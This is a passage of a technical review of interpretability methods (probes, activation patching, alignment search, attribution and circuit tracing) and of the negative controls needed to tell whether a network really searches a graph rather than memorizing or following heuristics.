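*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained and untrained LSTMs, which are networks that read a sentence one word at a time and update their activations at each word. A probe trained on all the labelled data identified parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy on an untrained LSTM and 97.0% on the best trained one. Guessing each word's most common tag gave 89.9%.

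With 1% of the labelled data, the probe's accuracy fell to 74.5% on the untrained LSTM but only to 94.8% on the best trained one. Guessing from word identity alone, with the same amount of data, gave 81.8%, which was better than the probe on the untrained network. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data memorizes combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word, and these worked better on the untrained networks than on any trained one.

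Probes can also decode a structural property of the whole input from a network with random weights. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) tested probes for the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree. Always guessing the most common depth was right 17.9% of the time, but a probe on one untrained LSTM was right 46.2% of the time. When the same architecture had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the probe was right only 41.6% of the time. The untrained LSTM used word vectors from another trained model, so it had some learned information, but it hadn't been trained to work out tree depth.

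An untrained network is therefore a much better baseline than guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a statistical test that compares a trained network with 100 randomly reinitialized copies. In the paper's experiments, probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. For probes that predicted parts of speech, the test found a difference only in the middle layers.

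Its third experiment suggests a useful control for graphs stored in the weights, which is to compare probes on trained layers with probes on randomized ones. The experiment used probes to predict the coordinates of places from a language model's activations. The model's input embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and passing them through randomized layers reduced this to about 38%. Probes on the trained later layers did clearly better than probes on the randomized layers.

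An experimenter could also keep the vertex embeddings of a trained graph network and randomize the layers above them. If a distance probe still succeeds, the embeddings probably already contained the distances, as in the geometric memory that Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe. The network would then probably not have needed to compose edges while answering.

A score near the untrained baseline doesn't prove that the trained network lacks the information. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was 96.3% accurate on an untrained network and 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer. But its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the ELMo layer, so the probe probably relied less on recognizing individual words there.

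A distance probe's score above the untrained baseline does not prove that a network searches. A memorizing network has learned to separate its questions, and a heuristic-only network has learned to compute its cue. Either kind of learning could raise the score.

### Information the network has no use for

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, probed trained networks for information that couldn't help them with their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the answer. This left 69,652 pairs for training. They trained a comparison network on the same number of pairs with verbs in any tense. They repeated the experiment for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular.

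They then trained probes to read each property from sentences in which it varied. The training and test sets shared none of the words that carried the property, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorizing them. The table gives the results for one LSTM design. Guessing would score 50%.

| Probed property | Property constant during training | Property varied during training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.8% | 82.9% |
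| Number of the subject | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Number of the object | 75.5% | 76.1% |

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the scores for tense fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. These are still above chance and almost equal, so whether tense was useful for the task made no clear difference.

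In a synthetic task without language, the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. Half of the strings had a *c* inserted at random after the first letter. The *c* was noise, but a probe could detect it considerably better than chance. It was easier to detect in larger networks, which did no better on the main task. Making the probe larger didn't necessarily help, so the probe's capacity doesn't seem to explain the result.

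This is the closest published precedent for a heuristic-only control. The networks are trained, they perform their task, and the experimenter knows from the training data that they did not need the probed property. Networks with random weights did not need it either, but they are untrained and do not perform the task. Ketha and Ramaswamy's image classifiers are a similar case for memorizing networks. They were trained on shuffled labels but still contained information about the true ones.

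An experimenter could run a graph version by training one network only on in-context graphs where the neighbour with more outgoing edges always leads to the goal. Choosing that neighbour, the degree rule, would then answer every training question correctly, so the network would gain nothing by composing edges. A second network would train on equally many unfiltered graphs. After checking on adversarial graphs that the first network follows the degree rule, the experimenter would run the same distance probe on both. If the scores were equal, the probe's success on the second network would not be evidence of search. No published study appears to have done this with route-finding networks.

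The analogy with tense is imperfect, because tense is usually visible in a single verb and a network can easily preserve it by accident. A network is less likely to preserve the distance between vertices four steps apart, which it would have to compute from several edges. Short distances, and cues that correlate with distance, are more likely to survive, so the experimenter should report the probe's score separately for each distance. There is also a small chance that the first network composes edges although it doesn't need to, in which case a positive probe result would be correct.

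### Raw inputs and small probes

Running the same probe on the raw input measures how much the network has added. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, a probe for tense was 89.2% accurate on an untrained LSTM and 89.1% accurate on the average of the input's word vectors. For tree depth, accuracy was 46.2% on the untrained network and 37.1% on the average. The network's random weights had made tree depth easier to decode, so the raw input was too weak a baseline for tree depth.

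A raw-input probe also has to match the capacity of the probe it is compared with. The edges in the prompt determine every distance, so a large enough network trained on them could learn to search and would then match any result. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether language models have seen benchmark questions before, requires both a task with random labels and the strongest possible classifier built from surface differences in the input. For graphs, that classifier would use node degrees, the number of edges, and whether an edge directly joins the start to the goal. It would detect a distance probe that relied on these features, but not one that relied on a cue the experimenter left out.

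Limiting the probe's capacity makes memorization harder. Hewitt and Liang found that fewer hidden units and stronger weight decay could both raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular method, mostly didn't raise selectivity. But the probe that memorized the lookup table was linear and had only 14 weights, so a small probe can still memorize a small graph. A small probe also doesn't help when the network encodes something that it doesn't use.

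Another way to limit a probe is to restrict it to a few features from a sparse autoencoder. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried this on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage over simple methods such as logistic regression. Such probes often did worse when the test data differed in kind from the training data, which is a drawback for testing on unfamiliar graphs.

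A small probe also makes a negative result harder to interpret. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that failing to find a property can be more meaningful than finding it. *Excess Separability* treats a negative result as weak evidence, because a linear probe misses anything the network encodes nonlinearly. The second view seems safer for search detection, which is another reason to pair each negative control with a positive one.

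### A probe result that would still count

The most convincing target for a probe is a quantity that it can't calculate directly from the input. The parity of a string of bits (whether it contains an even number of 1s) is a simple example. No linear probe on the raw bits can compute it exactly, since changing any one bit reverses the answer. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on trained networks read parity with at least 99.97% accuracy, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50%. Such a result is good evidence that the network computed the parity.

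For search, a comparable target is whether a vertex can reach a goal at least three edges away in a new graph listed in the prompt. The test graphs should come in pairs that differ by an edge swap that reverses the answer, like the earlier replacement of C→G and D→E with C→E and D→G. If the experimenter also relabels the vertices at random in every pair, no single edge reveals the answer and the probe can't memorize the depths of particular vertices.

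A linear probe that was right about both graphs in nearly every pair would be strong evidence that the network composes edges. The same probe should fail on the raw input, on untrained networks, and on trained networks that memorize or count degrees. If the network joins edges layer by layer, as Saparov and colleagues and Ye and colleagues describe, the probe should also recover longer distances only from later layers, a pattern that a degree rule would not predict.

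This still wouldn't establish that the network uses the result to choose its first step, because probes could also read the *c* in Ravichander and colleagues' strings, which was useless for the task. Testing whether the network uses the result requires patching.

The edge swap can't be used when the graph is stored in the weights. A probe could read the same distances from a network with geometric memory as from one that composes edges for each question, so probe results alone probably can't show that a network searches such a graph.

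## Patching tested on networks that do not search

Researchers use patching to support stronger claims than probes allow, because replacing an activation that has no influence on the answer shouldn't change the answer. Brinkmann and colleagues, for instance, swapped stored pieces of path between trees and concluded that their network needed these pieces on long routes.

To claim that a network computes an intermediate step of a search, a researcher writes down an algorithm in which that step is a variable. The researcher runs the network on two questions, the base and the source, and copies the activation that supposedly contains the variable from the source run into the base run. The algorithm predicts what the network should now answer. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), a score that Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, credit to Atticus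 Geiger and colleagues, is the share of swaps for which the prediction is right:

IIA = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[network(*bᵢ* ← *sᵢ*) = algorithm(*bᵢ* ← *sᵢ*)]

*N* is the number of swaps, and *bᵢ* ← *sᵢ* means that base question *bᵢ* receives the variable's value from source question *sᵢ*. The bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

### A lookup table with a perfect score

Suppose a network answers questions about routes that start at S on the seven-edge graph. A researcher suspects that the network finds the second vertex after S and then picks the neighbour of S that leads there. For the goals C and G, the second vertex is C, so the answer is A. For D and E, the second vertex is D, so the answer is B.

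The network has only a table. Its query state, the activation that contains the question, consists of seven numbers, one for each goal. The current goal's number is 1 and the others are 0. The score for answer A is the sum of the numbers for goals A, C and G, and the score for answer B is the sum of the other four. The network outputs the answer with the higher score.

Copying the whole query state from the E run into the G run changes the answer from A to B, as the hypothesis predicts. The prediction holds for all 12 ordered pairs of different goals among C, D, E and G, so the IIA is 100%. But the swap replaces the question, so any network that receives its question through this state will answer the source question, however it computes the answer. The score also needs a baseline, because a swap that did nothing would be right for the 4 pairs in which both goals have the same answer.

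### Swapping less than the whole question

A narrower swap would copy only the second vertex and leave the goal in place. In a network that worked as the researcher suspects, part of the activations would be the same for C and G but different for E. Copying that part from the E run into the G run should change the answer to B, even though the rest of the state still contains G. The table has no such part, so leaving G's number alone and swapping any of the other six produces at most a tie.

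Researchers usually don't know in advance which part to swap, so they look for a direction in the activations, a weighted combination of the numbers, and this brings the problem back. One such direction gives C and G a weight of ½ and D and E a weight of −½. Swapping the E run's value along this direction into the G run turns the state into ½ for G, D and E and −½ for C. A then scores 0 and B scores 1, so the answer changes to B. All 12 swaps work again. Among these four goals, the second vertex and the answer always change together, so the swaps can't distinguish a direction that controls the answer from one that contains the second vertex.

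Holding out a goal exposes this trick. The direction that works best for C, D and E gives G no weight, and after a swap from E into G, answer A still scores higher, 0.65 to 0.5. But this helps only where the state lists the goals separately. In a later layer, the network may already have looked up the answer in its table, and a direction for the answer would then work for every goal.

If the graph is in context, a better swap keeps the goal and the answer the same in both runs. The base run uses the original graph and the question "S to E", whose route is S-B-D-E. The source run uses the same question, but with the labels C and D exchanged throughout the graph, so the route becomes S-B-C-E and the answer is still B. The patch copies only the second vertex after S into the base run, so that C replaces D. In the base graph, A leads to C, so a network that works as the researcher suspects should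 now answer A, which it did in neither run. Copying the goal, the answer or the vertices' degrees would leave the answer at B. A failure would count against only this hypothesis, since the network might search in a different way.

### Maps flexible enough to fit almost any network

Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates the choice of which part to swap. It transforms the activations with a reversible function, the alignment map, swaps a few of the transformed numbers, and reverses the transformation. Gradient descent adjusts the map until the swaps produce the answers that the hypothesized algorithm predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that swapping individual neurons is often DAS with a map that leaves the activations unchanged.

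Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions:

1. One can list the possible inputs, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
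5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map in two steps. The first makes every transformed number identify the whole input, so any number the experimenter swaps also determines the variable's value. The second handles the swaps, which create combinations of numbers that no ordinary input produces. The algorithm specifies an answer for each combination, and by the third assumption some activation produces that answer, so the map can translate the combination into that activation. An unused activation is always available because the inputs are countable, while activations fill a continuous space. The map therefore performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

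The lookup table for questions from S meets all five assumptions. Therefore, some map gives a perfect IIA for the claim that the table finds the second vertex first, and other maps give a perfect IIA for the claim that it runs any other algorithm small enough to fit.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting and say it doesn't guarantee that training will find the map or that the map will work on new inputs. They therefore used reversible neural networks as maps to test what training finds in practice.

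One test used Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The hypothesized variable was the order of the names. Flexible maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialized models of every size tested. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. In a second test, on small networks that judge whether two equality statements have the same truth value, the most flexible map scored over 80% on random weights, where chance is about 50%.

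The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks because they don't solve the task, so these results are separate evidence. They are also the closest thing in this work to a negative control. The maps were scored on held-out examples, so memorizing the training swaps can't explain the results. However, IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. Experiments on graphs should likewise hold out whole vertices, as with probes.

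### What linear maps restore

Limiting the map to linear functions removes most of this freedom. With linear maps, IIA on the largest Pythia model approached 100% only at the end of training and roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Linear maps can also show where a network represents something. In the equality task, linear IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests the intermediate results were harder to manipulate there. With flexible maps, this difference between layers disappeared.

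The restriction helps only if the network represents the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a variable in a nonlinear form, but it cites small recurrent networks that clearly do. Networks trained on small graphs may be more like these recurrent networks, so a low linear score is weak evidence that a network doesn't search.

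A high linear score can also be misleading. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, which implies the maps had learned part of the task. They also cite earlier work in which such methods beat chance on random networks. A linear direction also fitted the lookup table.

### Directions that control an answer without containing its cause

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a single direction can pass a patching test by joining two unrelated ones. The first, which they call disconnected, differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. The second, which they call dormant, could change the output but has the same value for both inputs. Patching along a unit vector **v** gives

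new activation = base + (*p*_source − *p*_base) **v**,

where *p* is the activation's projection onto **v**. If **v** lies halfway between the two directions, the difference in the disconnected one moves the activation along the dormant one, and the output changes.

This could produce a false positive in a heuristic-only network. Suppose a network on the seven-edge graph uses the degree rule, and its activation has two numbers. The first, which no later layer uses, happens to be 2 for the goals C and G and −2 for D and E. The second is B's outgoing edge count minus A's, which is always 1. The network answers B if the second number is positive and A if it is negative, so it always answers B.

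Patching along **v** = (1, −1)/√2 from the G run into the E run moves the activation from (−2, 1) to (0, −1), and the answer changes to A. The reverse patch gives (0, 3), so the answer is B. Of the 12 swaps, 10 match the hypothesis that the network finds the second vertex, an IIA of 83%, although the network ignores the goal. Swapping either number alone never changes the answer. Another warning sign is that the IIA is higher than the network's accuracy, which is only 50% on these four goals.

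Makelov and colleagues report such a direction in GPT-2, on the same kind of name task that Sutter and colleagues later used. DAS found it in an MLP layer that, according to earlier analysis, contributes little to the task. They expect similar directions in many MLP layers. They consider patches to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, less prone to the problem, and they present one direction found there as a success.

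### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see the effect as a property of the network's geometry. Inputs normally vary a network's activations along some directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful representation can overlap with those directions.

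They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. The test splits a direction into a part that doesn't affect the next layer and a part that does, then patches the second part alone. If most of the effect disappears, the direction counts as illusory. Makelov and colleagues had given a toy network whose three hidden units have the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and whose output is 0·*x* + 2·0 + 1·*x*. The third unit obviously carries the signal. Patching it from 1 to 5 changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching only the part that affects the output gives 1.8, so the third unit would count as an illusion.

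This counterexample depends on scale. The patching formula requires a unit vector, and rescaling the readable part to unit length makes the patch give the full 5. (According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should make the gap larger.) But the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory in this toy network then also gives 5. With or without rescaling, the test does not distinguish the good direction from the bad one here, so the reply's broader criticism of the test still holds.

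Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. In the MLP layers, IIA was at most 4.2%, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had instead relied on how much a patch narrowed the gap between the scores of the two names. This measure reached 46.7% in a case where IIA was 4.2%. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got about 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to one pair of facts. Such a direction may support only the algorithm "return the source's answer". The whole-state swap on the lookup table also supports only that algorithm.

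However, low scores no longer solve the problem in general, because Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found directions of this kind that control the output well. They trained a map to make the gender of a sentence's subject determine whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". No competent English model follows this rule, but the map gave strong control over the verb in a Pythia model. The map was a rotation followed by a linear map on only two dimensions. Rotations alone had some effect but were much less consistent.

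Their second case was a hypothesis that other researchers had found plausible, that Llama 3.1 8B uses a "carry the one" variable when it adds two-digit numbers. The map again produced the predicted answers. But deleting the two dimensions it had found reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore hardly needed those two dimensions for addition, even though they could control the answer.

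*Parasite Features* also proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. The paper treats Makelov and colleagues' illusions as a special case and calls such combinations unfaithful because the two directions are causally unrelated. It doesn't fully define "causally unrelated", only giving conditions that should usually be sufficient.

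There is still no agreed test for whether a direction that controls a network's output is one the network itself uses. Wu and colleagues would count a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's causal structure. In search detection, experimenters can count false reports without settling that question if they use a control whose mechanism is known. The degree-rule network ignores the goal, so a report that it finds the second vertex on the route is false, whether or not the network uses the direction that produced the report.

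### When a patch changes nothing

Patching can also miss a real mechanism. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that some components of large language models stay inactive until another component is removed, then take over its function. Removing that other component therefore changes little, even though the model normally relies on it. A network may also have several circuits for the same behaviour.

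This weakens the deletion test for "carry the one", as *Parasite Features* acknowledges. It also means an experimenter can't certify a negative control by patching out a suspected search component and finding no effect. The experimenter should run the same patches on a positive control too.

### Patching in random activations

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) used a different control in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, replacing the patched activations with random ones. They studied how a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, solves 32 arithmetic word problems. The model wrote out its reasoning in one run and answered directly in the other. They copied the outputs of selected attention heads from the first run into the second, just after the words "The answer is", and measured how far the model's predictions moved towards those of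 the first run.

Activations from the same problem moved the predictions the most. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce the improvement. These results reject the null hypothesis that any disturbance of these heads would have the same effect, which shows that the content of the activations matters.

The control was less clear-cut when Dura and colleagues deleted heads. The intact model solved 21 of the 32 problems by written reasoning. It solved only 0 or 2, depending on the selection measure, after they deleted the heads selected with real activations, and 12 after they deleted heads chosen at random. After they deleted the heads that responded most to random activations, it solved 4 or 9. As Dura and colleagues note, these heads are "not a purely random baseline", because the selection favours heads that are sensitive to any disturbance.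 When the model answered directly, deleting them did about as much damage as deleting the heads selected with real activations. Some of the damage may therefore reflect general sensitivity, although 32 problems are too few to say how much.

The lookup table would easily pass a random-activation control for search detection. The real swap produces the predicted answer every time, while replacing the query state with random numbers centred on zero produces it about half the time. The difference is real, but it comes from the identity of the goal. Random activations remove the goal, the answer, the degrees and any intermediate steps together, so the control can't show which of them caused the effect. A heuristic-only network keeps the goal, the degrees and the answer but lacks the composed path, so running the same swaps on it tests whether the method falsely detects search from ordinary information.

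## Attribution and circuit tracing tested on networks that do not search

Patching activations one at a time is slow in a network with many components, so researchers often score all the components at once and examine those with high scores. They can also score the edges listed in the prompt this way. Finding the highest-scoring edges on the correct route suggests that the network followed that route, but some of those edges may also score highly in a network that never follows a route.

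### Edges that happen to lie on the path

Suppose a heuristic-only network reads only the edges that touch the start or the goal. For the question "S to G" on the seven-edge graph, these are S→A, S→B and C→G. None of these edges connects A or B to C, so the network can't tell which branch is right. Yet two of the three highlighted edges (67%) lie on the path S-A-C-G, compared with three of the graph's seven edges (43%).

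A result on one graph is weak evidence, because three edges chosen at random include at least two from the path 37% of the time. But the network would exceed chance by the same amount on every relabelled copy of the graph. Over 100 copies, random choices would almost never average 67%, so a comparison with random edges would give a highly significant result even though the network doesn't search.

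The table compares this network with three others, assuming that attribution highlights every edge a network reads.

| Network | Highlighted edges | Share of highlights on the path | Share of the path highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads edges at the start and goal | S→A, S→B, C→G | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Uses the degree rule | S→A, S→B, A→C, B→D, B→F | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Searches back from the goal | C→G, A→C, S→A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
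| Searches forward from the start | All seven | 3 of 7 | 3 of 3 |

The network that searches forward has no more overlap than random edges, because it also explores the wrong branch. Scores based on deleting edges would help, since deleting D→E doesn't change the network's answer. The degree rule scores slightly below chance, so an experimenter who used only that heuristic as a negative control would wrongly conclude that overlap is a safe measure.

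Longer paths reveal that the network reads just the edges at the start and goal, but only if the experimenter measures how much of the path attribution highlights. With two branches of ten edges each, attribution still highlights three edges, two of them on the path. The share of highlighted edges that are on the path stays at 67%, while the share of the path that is highlighted falls from 67% to 20%.

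Another remedy is to compare each path edge with edges in a similar position off the path. The seven-edge graph has no second edge into G, so the experimenter adds one, H→G, from a new vertex that S can't reach:

- Of the edges that leave the start, S→A is on the path and S→B is not. The network highlights both.
- Of the edges that enter the goal, C→G is on the path and H→G is not. The network highlights both.
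- Of the edges that touch neither, A→C is on the path and B→D, B→F and D→E are not. The network highlights none of them.

Within each group, path edges now score no higher than the others, so the apparent path-following disappears. A network that searches should still respond more to deleting A→C than to deleting B→D.

### Circuit tracing on route-finding transformers

*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* applies attribution inside the network. The researchers trained five-layer transformers and then transcoders, which are sparse models that imitate parts of a network using separate, more readable features. The tracer links these features in a diagram showing how they contribute to the next token.

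In the paper's path-finding example, the route is 4→5→7 and the network is about to write 5. The trace shows the network merging the edges (4,5) and (5,7), which would be search if it uses the merged edges to choose 5. But each of these edges touches the start or the goal, so both would also appear in the trace of a network that only reads edges at the two ends. A trace that included a middle edge, on a route of three or more edges, would be better evidence.

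The paper measures merging across whole datasets with the score

*S*_E = *N*_select / *N*_pred,

where *N*_pred is the number of tokens the tracer extracts and *N*_select is the number of those that support the prediction. This is the share of highlights that are relevant, the same kind of measure that stayed at 67% in the example with ten-edge branches. On a version of path-finding in which vertices have attributes, the score was 0.94. On a different task, finding small patterns such as triangles, it stayed stable when the tracer kept more features, so it doesn't seem to depend on one particular cut-off. However, the paper gives no chance level for the score, and reports no results from an untrained, memorizing or heuristic-only network.

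The layers where merging occurs are also hard to interpret. In graphs with a density of 0.4 (the share of possible edges that are present), the tracer found many relevant edges in the first two layers. At a density of 0.6, it found them mainly in the third layer. The paper describes this shift as deeper processing. The shift probably doesn't come from joining longer chains of edges, because denser graphs usually have shorter routes.

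The same paper describes something close to an accidental negative control. The researchers trained a network on a graph of 3,000 vertices, then prompted it with a single vertex to test whether it could name the neighbours, which it did with high precision. This task requires only recalling single edges, yet the trace spread over several layers. The embedding and first layers were enough to recall one neighbour, while another needed support from every layer. A contribution that builds up layer by layer is therefore not a sign of search.

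A stricter control would be to run the tracer on a network like the one Dai and colleagues produced, which kept using edges missing from the prompt.

### Randomizing the weights

Researchers first tested attribution in this way on image classifiers. A saliency map scores each pixel by how much it affects the output, and people often judge the map by whether it outlines the right object. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some saliency maps still looked plausible after the network's weights were randomized. Such a map can't be evidence of what the network learned, since it hardly depends on training.

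A method that finds structure in a random network may still be describing that network correctly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to their own randomization tests in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A network with random weights still computes something, and it may preserve or even amplify structure in its input. It would be a mistake, though, to attribute this structure to training.

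As with probes, a difference from an untrained network is weak evidence of search. Suppose an untrained network's attribution scores are spread evenly over the seven edges, so their overlap with the path is about 43%. The trained network that reads only edges at the start and goal has an overlap of 67%. Its scores differ from the untrained network's, as the test requires, but it would still be wrong to conclude that it follows paths.

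*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites work in which changing the input altered an attribution map arbitrarily without changing the output. An attribution map that traces the route is therefore only weakly related to the answer it is supposed to explain.

### Readable features in random transformers

Circuit diagrams are easier to read when each part has a recognizable meaning, such as "the edge from A to C". Sparse autoencoders and transcoders provide such parts by splitting activations into features. Heap and colleagues tested whether the usual quality scores for sparse autoencoder features distinguish trained language models from random ones.

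They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each model. Some versions had all new weights, drawn to match the average and spread of each trained weight matrix. Another kept the trained word embeddings and randomized the rest, and another used the model's weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, even if the word was repeated.

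Heap and colleagues scored 100 features per autoencoder. For each feature, a large language model wrote a description of the text that activated it, then used the description to predict which of several highlighted words activated the feature.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control with random word vectors scored near chance. The autoencoders' reconstruction measures were also broadly more similar between trained and random models than between either and the control. This failure to distinguish trained from random models is not universal, since the random versions of the smallest model had relatively low scores and earlier researchers had found a clear difference in one-layer transformers.

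One possible reason is that a random layer can preserve the input's features. Suppose the input vector is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of mostly zeros that records, for example, which words are present, and *D* assigns each entry a direction. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but not the sparse list *z*, so an autoencoder may still recover it. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for this in toy models. They also found evidence that random networks can make data look sparser than it was, and left open which effect matters more.

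Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the random ones with a different measure, which was how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. This spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as expected if features became more abstract. It tended to be low in the random models because many features responded to only one word or a few.

Features for single vertices or edges, like those found in the maze transformers, may therefore be easy to name even in a network with random weights.

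However, autoencoders may find meaningful structure in random networks more easily when the data is language. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that words for specific concepts are rare, so the sparse structure of text already matches its meaning, whereas a useful idea in a board game, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare. Graph tasks are probably more like chess, but nobody seems to have checked.

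### Many circuits for one behaviour

Finding a circuit that reproduces a network's answers doesn't show that it is the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check nearly every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

In one study, researchers deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections from a network that computed XOR, and found 85 circuits that still computed it perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where interchange interventions gave a perfect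 score. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 places altogether.

When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that exhaustive studies of this kind also found several incompatible explanations for random networks. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about alignment maps supports a similar conclusion for trained networks when the maps are unrestricted, but the XOR result does not depend on unrestricted maps.

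These numbers probably overstate the problem for route-finding. XOR has only four inputs apart from noise, so many circuits can get all of them right, whereas a route-finding circuit has to be right on thousands of graphs. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, though those layers were also tiny.

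Several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control the network. They are a problem for search detection when one circuit composes edges and another, equally accurate, does not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of equally accurate circuits in the same network. An input *X* is 0 or 1, two components *P* and *Q* each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Deleting *P* or *Q* alone does not change the output, so the circuits {*P*}, {*Q*} and {*P*, *Q*} all reproduce it perfectly. Preferring smaller circuits still leaves {*P*} and {*Q*} tied.

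Forcing *P* to 1 while *X* is 0 distinguishes the circuits. The network outputs 1, but the circuit {*Q*} predicts 0 because it leaves out *P*. The same test on *Q* rules out {*P*}, so only the circuit with both components remains.

A network partway through grokking could be in a similar position, with *P* as its stored table and *Q* as a circuit that composes edges. Either alone would answer the training questions correctly, so a researcher could report search after isolating *Q* or a lookup table after isolating *P*. To choose between these reports, researchers would have to make *P* and *Q* disagree and see which one the output matches.

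### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned common claims about circuits into five statistical tests and applied them to six circuits that other researchers had described. Two were synthetic, made by compiling ordinary programs into transformer weights. The other four came from trained transformers, and their tasks were continuing a repeated sequence (induction), choosing the right name in a sentence, choosing a later year, and completing a program's documentation.

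| Test | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Do the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often? | Only the synthetic circuits passed |
| Independence | Without the circuit, is the rest of the model's performance unrelated to the full model's? | The synthetic and induction circuits passed |
| Minimality | Does every connection matter more than a randomly added one? | The synthetic, induction and documentation circuits passed |
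| Sufficiency | Does the circuit match the model better than random circuits do? | All four trained circuits passed, against random circuits of different sizes |
| Partial necessity | Does removing the circuit do more damage than removing a random one of the same size? | All four passed against random circuits from the rest of the model, but the documentation circuit failed against ones drawn from the whole model |

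The name and year circuits failed all three of the stricter tests, but they still matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of its connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the year circuit's connections and a fifth of the name circuit's with little effect.

The results for damage were less reliable. For the name and year tasks, replacing the activations throughout the model with ones from an altered sentence had less effect than replacing only those in the circuit. This did not happen when Shi and colleagues set the activations to zero instead. They conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

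These tests can reject a badly chosen circuit, but their random circuits come from the same model, so those circuits aren't negative controls for search. Suppose a network stores the 14-row table in a few components and a researcher finds exactly those components. The circuit gives the same answers as the network, removing it destroys the network's ability to give them, and it has no unnecessary parts, so it would pass all five tests. If the researcher described the circuit as a search, the tests would not reveal the error, because they check where a computation happens but not which algorithm it follows.

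### Approximation error is a separate problem

Some high scores are wrong even as measurements. Attribution patching estimates the result of patching every component without actually patching each one. If *M*(*a*) is the score of the answer when a component has activation *a*, replacing *a* with *a* + δ has the true effect

Δ = *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*).

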